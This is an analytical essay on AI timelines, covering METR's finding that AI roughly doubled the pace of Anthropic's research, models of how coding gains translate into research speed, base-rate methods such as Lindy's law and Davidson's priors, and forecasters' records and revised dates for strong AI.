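METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall rate has doubled, that means AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times what it was, but if the overall rate has risen to only 1.3 times what it was, AI alone has raised it to about 1.24 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

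Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors move faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR's staff did not all agree on the overall estimate. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

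Anthropic's private figures agree with METR's, though they draw on much of the same data. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

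The result surprised people who were well placed to predict it. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project has since incorporated METR's figures into its forecasts. Without seeing the redacted evidence, a reader might reasonably estimate a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times, which is still more than Greenblatt expected.

### Why faster coding need not mean faster invention

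In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and earlier surveys give a reason for caution. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

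Code is easier to count than value. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, tried to work out how much research it represented. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their output rises to

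8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

This is more than the limit of two that applies when someone must do fixed amounts of coding and other work. But researchers can change the mix, for instance by writing code for an experiment instead of arguing about whether it would succeed. One of METR's interviewees said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more.

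But some of the extra code may be padding. In an earlier METR trial, programmers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for each job. Correcting for that, and for AI being less helpful with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. People also write programs they would never have bothered with before, such as one that diagrams all the tasks in a project, which adds to the amount of code but not much to the research. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

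The next step loses more of the gain, because research also needs computing power for experiments. A model that takes an afternoon to program may need weeks to train. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is

(researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes research only 1.8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code therefore yields less than a twofold increase in the pace of research, and this calculation doesn't account for the quality of the ideas.

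Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Models improve partly because developers use more computation to train them, but AI has not sped up that growth, so better methods must account for all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that methods must be advancing two to three times as fast as before. If people and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers must be working at the square of that speed, or four to nine times as fast. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when people find them faster, so she raises the estimate to about ten times, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each day that passes.

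A tenfold speed-up is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported and far above Kwa's 2.8. Part of the gap exists because Kwa's figures are from the spring and the models have improved since then. His calculation also leaves out help with thinking, reading and planning. But in April, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up of all their work very unlikely.

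Cotra's steps can be repeated for the bottom of METR's range, a 1.3-fold speed-up in overall progress. Using Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.6-fold a year from computation and 3.0-fold from methods, this speed-up requires methods to advance 1.65 times as fast and researchers to work 2.7 times as fast, which is almost exactly Kwa's figure. Doubling overall progress requires methods to advance about 3.2 times as fast and researchers to work about ten times as fast. Anyone who finds that tenfold speed-up implausible therefore has a reason, apart from the benchmarks, to prefer the lower part of METR's range.

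### Bottlenecks and compounding

In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O’Shei (2026) expects the acceleration to stall for the reason in Kwa's formula. Engineers who can write and debug an experiment in hours still need chips, electricity and clean data to run it, so faster programming leaves more experiments waiting to run. METR looked for such limits and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns.

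O'Shei's argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long the queue is. METR saw relevant data, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Computing power is also growing, threefold a year by Kwa's estimate, which by his formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast even if researchers got no faster. METR's finding deserves more weight for 2027 than a general argument does, and much less for the years after.

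Development will keep accelerating only if each generation of models speeds up the work on the next by more than that work grows. Suppose the first generation takes a year to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of work on the next. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of generations fit into two years. If each needs twice as much work as the last, every generation still takes a year. If each needs three times as much, each takes longer than the last. METR's figures cover about one year, which is too short to show which of these cases is closest.

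### Could AI find what is missing?

All of METR's public measurements concern well-specified tasks, and the results would be the same whether or not strong AI still needs a basic invention. Improving steam engines twice as fast would have given farmers better steam engines but not the tractor. AI can shorten the wait for a basic invention only if it helps with the search, and whether it can help depends on what the invention is like.

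Automated search would suit some inventions well. The transformer's inventors tested it in 2017 by translating between languages, and trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. A company today could have agents try thousands of designs of that size and score each one automatically. Current models are already good at related work. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Cheap experiments would also let companies test more unlikely ideas, which matters if they neglect new approaches as long as the old ones keep working.

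Other inventions might not show their value in a small test. A method of continual learning could look worse than ordinary training for the first week and better after a year. If Byrnes is right about a brain-like algorithm, its early versions might score below LLMs on every existing benchmark, and a search guided by those benchmarks would discard them. Somebody would first have to devise a better test, and METR found that models were poor at that kind of work.

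Recognising a discovery can also take longer than making it, as it did with fission. Fermi's group had already split uranium without realising it, so a reader who took Ida Noddack's suggestion seriously would have helped them much more than further experiments. An AI that has read every paper in a field might be good at noticing a neglected one.

The results in mathematics have weakened the claim that present AI systems could never contribute a new idea, and METR's work makes it likely that these systems already speed up the researchers looking for one. In October 2026, the search still depended on those researchers. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that made them think it might do so soon.

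## If a breakthrough is still needed, how long might it take?

Trends in AI progress can't be used to predict when a breakthrough will happen. People who think strong AI still needs one can only estimate the wait from how long similar inventions took in the past. These estimates range from about six years to about a thousand, depending mostly on what the forecaster decides to count.

### Nine more years

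In his May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the wait for the next big invention using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old and nobody has come up with anything as revolutionary since, so he expects to wait nine more years.

The law follows from a single assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the first quarter of it, with at least three times as long still to go. In general, if *a* years have passed, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

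a / (a + t)

Nine years after the transformer, the chance of waiting more than three more years for an equally big invention is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance it comes within three. For something as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, and there is a 25% chance it comes within about five. He points out that people who think LLMs are enough expect to wait roughly three to five years anyway. But the formula also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for an invention as big as the transformer, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 144 years for one as big as deep learning.

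Alexander's list of landmarks shows how little the law narrows down the date of the next breakthrough. The list has nothing between the multilayer network of 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years into that gap, the law would have implied even odds of a successor by 1985, 25 years too early. In 2009, a year before deep learning arrived, it would have implied even odds by 2051. Neither error refutes the law, since in 1976 it implied a 21% chance that the wait would last as long as it did.

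A more serious problem for the missing-ingredient view is that the law estimates the wait for the *next* invention as big as the transformer, which may not be the one strong AI needs. A large world model, for example, could change robotics completely and still be unable to learn a job.

### Seventy years of failure

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy criticises reasoning like Lindy's law with the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would guess that it will come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer. People also know something about ambitious research projects before the projects begin, and Davidson tries to quantify that knowledge.

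Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears how much work and computing power have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what this person could reasonably expect.

The simplest approach treats each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, starts as if one success and one failure had already occurred. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson counts 64 failed years through the end of 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by 2036. Lindy's law also gives 20%, since it puts the chance of 16 more years without AGI at 64/(64 + 16), or 80%.

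However, Laplace's rule would also have told the researchers of 1956 that they had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, the chance that the very first trial succeeds. If that is 1/N, the chance after *n* failures is

1 / (N + n)

The full formula has another setting, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, but Davidson mostly leaves it at the value that gives this simple version.

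He estimates the first-trial probability from several kinds of comparable project. For example, eleven ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields set out to achieve took a median of 75 years, and famous mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. Sixty-four years of failure lower that estimate only to 1/364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

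So a long record of failure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who started at 1/300 would hardly have changed their estimate by 2020. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away because researchers have failed for seventy years must have thought so to begin with.

Davidson also defines a trial in two other ways. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have done on AI, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, the chance is 15%. Both research and computation have grown fast, so each calendar year contains more of these trials. His overall estimate, which starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure ranges from 1% with more pessimistic settings to 18% with more optimistic ones.

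Those estimates are already out of date. Davidson calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his 8% estimate should fall to 4.6%. But his central forecast was that the largest training run would grow about 20,000-fold between 2020 and 2036, and by 2025 GPT-4.5 had reached more than half of that growth, measured in factors of ten. Faster growth means more failed trials so far, but also more trials in the years to come.

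He calls his arguments from comparable projects fairly weak, and says that someone else's estimate could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. A more serious limitation is that the person in isolation has never heard of LLMs. Few sceptics are in that position, since most accept that neural networks are part of the answer, even if LLMs are not. Davidson intended the result as a starting point, to be revised based on what AI can do.

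### Counting insights

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, says that his method doesn't suit anyone who knows what fraction of the work is done. The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model for people willing to guess that fraction. The group listed the insights in the history of AI that were at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 design for networks that handle sequences, and fitted a straight line to the number found since 1945.

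If researchers have found a fraction *f* of the necessary insights in *T* years, and keep going at the same pace, they will need another

T × (1 − f) / f

years. For the 81 years since 1945, that means nine more years if they have found 90% of the insights, 81 if they have found half, and 729 if they have found a tenth.

Nobody knows *f*, so the model can also use a Pareto distribution to spread probability across its possible values. The chance that strong AI needs more than *k* times as many insights as people have found is then 1/k^α, where a larger α makes the chance fall faster as *k* grows. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the model, this gives a 4% chance of strong AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median arrival date after 3000.

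An exponent of about 0.23 reproduces all of those figures, and it means being nearly 60% confident that AI needs more than ten times as many insights as it has. With an exponent of 1, the formula becomes Lindy's law starting from 1945, and the median wait drops from a thousand years or more to 81 years. The list of insights therefore has very little effect on the answer. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five quantitative models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3%, Davidson's 28%, and Cotra's forecast based on the brain's computing power 50%.

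Davidson's rule is also Lindy's law, but with imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. A first-trial probability of 1/300 adds 299 such years. All these methods can therefore go in one table, with waits counted from the end of 2026.

| What the forecaster counts | Years in the formula | 25% chance within | Even odds within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
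| Time since modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Time since AI research began | 70 | 23 years | 70 years |
| Time since 1945, for insights with α = 1 | 81 | 27 years | 81 years |
| Time since AI research began, plus 299 | 369 | 123 years | 369 years |

The first two rows give the wait for another big invention, and the other three give the wait for strong AI itself. The bottom row would suit someone who thinks nothing since 1956 has brought strong AI any closer. Someone who thinks LLMs lack one thing would look nearer the top, but would need to allow for the chance that the next big invention doesn't supply it.

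### One breakthrough or several

Lindy's law covers a single invention. To estimate the wait for several, suppose that inventions as big as the transformer arrive at random, on average once every nine years. The chance that none arrives in *t* years is e^(−t/9), which falls to one half after 6.2 years. This wait is shorter than the nine years from Lindy's law because it assumes a known rate, whereas Lindy's law allows for the chance that the field is at the start of a long gap between inventions.

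If strong AI needs two such inventions, the chance that both have not yet arrived is

e^(−x) × (1 + x), where x = t/9

After 15 years, x is 1.67 and the chance is 0.19 × (1 + 1.67), or 50%. For three inventions, the expression in brackets becomes 1 + x + x²/2.

| Inventions still needed | 25% chance within | Even odds within | 75% chance within | Even odds if research goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
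| 1 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years | 3 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 15 years | 24 years | 8 years |
| 3 | 16 years | 24 years | 35 years | 12 years |

The six gaps that sceptics describe may amount to only two or three separate ones, and some of those may not need an invention. If the number of missing inventions is equally likely to be one, two or three, the chance that all of them would be made within ten years is 36%.

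Doubling the pace of research would halve every wait in the table, bringing the median forward by seven years if two inventions are missing and by twelve if three are. METR has found that AI roughly doubled the speed of some well-specified work at one company, but nobody has measured its effect on inventions of this size.

The table's figures are also based on inventions coming one after another. If different teams can look for them at the same time, and each search takes nine years on average, the median wait for two falls from 15 years to 11, and for three from 24 to 14. Part of the search is already running in parallel, since LeCun's company is working on world models while other laboratories work on memory. But some inventions depend on earlier ones, as training a model to reason at length depended on having a model that could write sentences.

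When Davidson split AGI into several independent breakthroughs, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 oddly rose, from 4.2% for one breakthrough to 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. He had kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same, and a project with many parts is unlikely to finish early, so more of that chance fell in the later decades. His model also makes no assumption about how many breakthroughs are already done, and there might be only one left. The wait depends on how many are still missing, and we can't learn that from a long list of everything intelligence requires.

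### Will inventions keep coming at the same pace?

The rate of one invention every nine years is based on a single gap that hasn't ended yet. Alexander's list supports other rates just as well. The four landmarks since 2010 are less than five years apart on average, which would make the median waits for one, two and three missing inventions about 3, 8 and 12 years. If we count landmarks back to the 1950s, the average gap is about 13 years and the median waits are 9, 22 and 35 years.

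The list is also one person's choice. It has no entries between 1967 and 2010, so it omits the LSTM, which the Median Group used as its yardstick, and the 1986 work that popularized backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change. Adding those two would cut the average gap since the 1950s to under ten years. Recent steps may also look bigger than they are. People in 2060 might not put training on human feedback in the same list as the neural network.

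Researchers may have found the easy ideas first, in which case later ones would take longer. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays about the same. The AI field has grown unusually fast, so he treats as an upper limit the estimate from Lindy's law, which predicts that the remaining wait will be about as long as the wait so far.

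The number of peer-reviewed papers on AI grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before 2019, according to figures that Open Philanthropy uses. At that rate, the total amount of research ever done doubles every six or seven years, so a breakthrough could arrive that often even if each took as much work as everything before it. If each took three times that much work, the gap would be about thirteen years. Alexander's reply is reasonable as long as growth continues, but after another 24 years at 11%, the field would be doing twelve times as much research a year as it does now, and AI would probably have to do most of it.

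Experiments have also become much cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost around $4.6 million and took about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, by some estimates. By 2025 the same amount of computation cost roughly $200,000. If the missing invention's value is only apparent at about that scale, hardly anyone could have found it before 2020, and the decades of failure before then are nearly irrelevant. Davidson tested something close to this by counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956. With optimistic first-trial probabilities and trials based on computation, the chance by 2036 rose to 28%.

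### From invention to use

Even after a breakthrough, strong AI would take time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and it took much longer for Newcomen's engine to be used outside mines. Alexander argues that the next delay will be shorter, because developers spent most of those five years scaling up and now have the computing power ready. He thinks that if someone invented a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to take the risk could quickly use it to train a network the size of a human brain.

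He is right about a large part of the delay. The biggest transformer of 2017 took about 2 × 10^19 operations to train, and GPT-3, three years later, took more than ten thousand times as many. A laboratory that already had the chips could make most of that increase at once. But ChatGPT came more than two years after GPT-3, and its developers needed much of that time to make a text predictor useful. They did this above all by training it on people's feedback, which Alexander counts as a separate landmark. More chips would not have shortened those two years much.

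Reasoning models are a more recent example. Researchers knew by 2022 that models did better when they wrote out their working, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Tillman (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, attributes a speed-up in overall AI progress mainly to this method. So the method took about two years to become a product, and perhaps another year to speed up overall progress.

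If the delay is likely to be between two and five years, the median date for one missing invention moves from about 2033 to between 2035 and 2038. For two missing inventions it becomes 2044 to 2047, and for three 2053 to 2056.

The delay could be longer for an invention that doesn't suit existing chips. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, the possible directions for a new paradigm include analogue computing and networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do. Either might need new factories before anyone could scale it up.

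A new method can also work in principle long before it is useful. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, readers discussed a hypothetical AI that could learn on the job but needed a hundred times as much practice as a person. An employee can usually do a task after seeing it five or ten times, but this AI would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, and one reader concluded that nobody would put up with that. Continual learning might therefore stay in the lab for years.

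### Would a new method start where LLMs stop?

Alexander also makes a bolder claim. He thinks laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from the same point at the same rate. If so, extrapolating from LLM progress would give the right date for strong AI even if LLMs never become strong AI themselves.

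Reasoning models are the best available test of this claim, and they did better than it predicts. On three of the four measures Epoch AI studied, they jumped above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast. But a reasoning model is an LLM with further training, so it was bound to start at least where LLMs were. A technology that replaced LLMs would not have that advantage. Engineers took decades to develop Otto's four-stroke gas engine into one light enough for an airplane.

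A slow start need not cause a long delay. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a new method that at first needed a hundred times as much computation as an LLM for the same result would take about two years to reach the level where LLMs had stopped. The few months of confusion are less plausible, because they would be enough only if the right proposal already existed and the laboratories could recognise it. That might happen if the answer turned out to be a JEPA, but fusion researchers have always had plenty of proposals, and that has not brought them quick success.

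Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether anyone is looking for the missing invention yet. One argued that continual learning has little appeal for companies that release a new model every couple of months, because each customer's copy would have to start learning again after every upgrade. Another replied that companies racing to build AGI must already be trying everything. All the estimates above assume that the search has begun. If it starts in earnest only when scaling stalls, the years until then have to be added to those estimates.

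*From AGI to ASI* also says that paradigm shifts are likely to come mainly when existing methods reach their ceiling. It distinguishes them from evolutions such as continual learning, which large groups of researchers are already working on with the most advanced models. It calls predicting a true paradigm shift close to impossible and gives no date for one. On this analysis, people who think only evolutions are missing have little use for Lindy's law, because they can follow the progress of the research directly.

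Steven Byrnes, who thinks AI lacks a brain-like learning algorithm, agrees that LLMs will not become strong AI, but he expects an abrupt transition to whatever replaces them. LLMs were useful early because they copied what people had written. A system that learned from scratch, without that help, would look unimpressive for a long time, and most of the work would go into making it useful at all. Byrnes expects it then to pass human ability within two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run, because it would need so little computing power that the world's existing chips could run enormous numbers of copies. He thinks the invention is probably 5 to 25 years away. If he is right, there would be almost no delay between invention and use, and people watching benchmarks would get almost no warning.

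Critics object that if a much better method existed, someone would have found it by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes accepts that profitable inventions rarely lie undiscovered for long, but he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. In 2025 he also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize, perhaps simply because it was hard. Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude's help in November 2026. Byrnes was right that a long search can fail even when an answer exists, but he had also expected LLMs to be only ordinary research tools in the search for their successor, which now looks less likely.

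## When do forecasters now expect strong AI, and how good is their record?

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Both had seen programs prove theorems in logic when computers were only a few years old, and they probably expected the rest to follow at the same rate. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

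Some old forecasts look more plausible today. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds by 2028 since 2001, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It is too early to judge either forecast. The only forecasts of strong AI whose dates have passed are those that were too early, since a forecast of 2050 can't fail before 2050. The famous failures therefore make forecasters look more over-optimistic than they may have been.

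### Eighteen months of smaller forecasts

Forecasts about benchmarks and revenue can be checked much sooner than forecasts of strong AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of them with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

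| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
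| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's, so most people's errors were larger than his. He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model whose tiny score has just doubled may be about to do very well. On mathematics he was no better than the rest, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly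 expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Company leaders score much lower in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of its five settled predictions came true: that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably worse than average. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it nearly right.

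Scores like these are good evidence of who understood how fast AI was recently advancing, but the date of strong AI also depends on how much progress is still needed. Someone who underestimated the speed may still be right that a lot is needed. The errors also share a cause. Most would have been smaller if forecasters had assumed that the fast trend would continue, so they amount to one or two mistakes rather than five. And whenever AI speeds up, the most optimistic forecasters will look best.

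Even so, slow progress in mathematics or programming is no longer a reason to expect strong AI late. The researchers surveyed in 2024 were wrong by 28 years on a question in a field close to their own, which is a good reason to distrust their other distant dates.

### What the current dates refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI unusually exactly, as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

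| Forecaster | When | What would count | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| LEAP's experts | April to May 2026 | The definition above | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting sites, combined | December 2025 | AGI, as each site's questions define it | Even odds by 2030 |
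| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | Perhaps within five years |
| Rodney Brooks | 2026 | A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

The median expert in LEAP gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast is a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. People often quote the 2050 date without this condition. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median 80% and the median dates may come from different experts. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports that the experts answered between 20 April and 11 May, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

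The Metaculus figures are older. In December 2025, about 1,700 forecasters there expected "weakly general AI" in October 2027, but that is a much lower bar than strong AI, with requirements such as passing a Turing test, doing well in exams and learning a video game. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait on Metaculus has fallen from about fifty years to about five, even for a version of the question that includes robotics.

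Heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted. By that December, Anthropic and OpenAI were naming 2027 and 2028. These executives have seen unreleased models, but they also have investors to persuade. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been the most cautious of the three. In March 2025 he predicted AGI in five to ten years, and when he later said "maybe within five", he also thought it still needed one or two breakthroughs.

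Some forecasts give a date without defining what would count. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that nobody will know how to grade it. Benaich graded his ten predictions from the year before, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

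The most detailed of these forecasts has also changed the most. In November Lifland and colleagues concentrated on a milestone they call the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. A company has a SAR when it would rather rely on the AI with no human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. A SAR goes beyond the Automated Coder because it also has to choose what to try and work out what a result means, a skill the forecasters call *research taste*. The milestone beyond the SAR is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work and would count as strong AI on almost any definition based on ability.

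All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold, attributing 80% of the doubling to AI and assuming that the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

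They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
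| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI that improves itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line methods could give dates that are too late, because most of them leave out further speed-up from automation. The last method includes it. The forecasters run their model many times with different settings and keep only the runs in which AI has sped up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 meets this condition, and those that do tend to have settings that also make later progress fast. When the forecasters also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast date moves later, because the speed-up grows less steeply in the remaining runs.

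In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of an average researcher by September. A preliminary study by P-Zero Research offers some evidence for this, finding that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research on tasks with a checkable answer. But models still failed at designing tests for METR, a task with no checkable answer.

The agreement among the six dates is less impressive than it seems, because nearly all of them start from the same company's figures. The group's earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, and Kokotajlo took some confidence from how close the answers were. He had chosen the inputs to all three himself, though he tried not to look at the results while doing so.

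The simplest of the August methods shows which assumptions matter. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programming at a leading company. Kokotajlo put *u* at 2, guessed that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. Suppose *u* was really only 1.2, the top of the range that METR had measured in a trial. The wait becomes 5 × log₂(19 / 0.2), or about 33 months, which is just a year longer. But if *u* − 1 doubles every ten months instead of every five, the wait doubles to 42. So an error about today's speed-up does little harm, whereas an error about how fast it grows can move the date by years.

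Other readers of METR's report changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He complains that many people were reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

A single report may not justify a large change of mind for someone who believed the earlier model. Suppose a real 1.7-fold speedup in progress from AI made METR five times as likely to report a doubling. The report would then raise the model's 4% chance of such a speedup to only about 17%. The forecasters' jump makes sense if they never fully trusted that 4%, and they had said all along that they didn't. They could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong, and they published quickly and warned of possible errors.

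### Kokotajlo's round trip

Kokotajlo's median moved later, to 2030, and then back in under two years. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When | Median for AGI | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | No change since late 2022 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and slower gains from pretraining |
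| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Agreement with Greenblatt that very fast progress had not appeared |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | A new model in which AI speeds up its own development less |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027, judging by the group's range | METR's report on Anthropic |

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, told a story of how superintelligence might arrive in 2027. They thought that was the single most likely year, but their medians were later, because strong AI could arrive decades after 2027 but no more than a couple of years before it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI in 2050. Newspapers nonetheless presented the later dates forecast in 2025 as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027.

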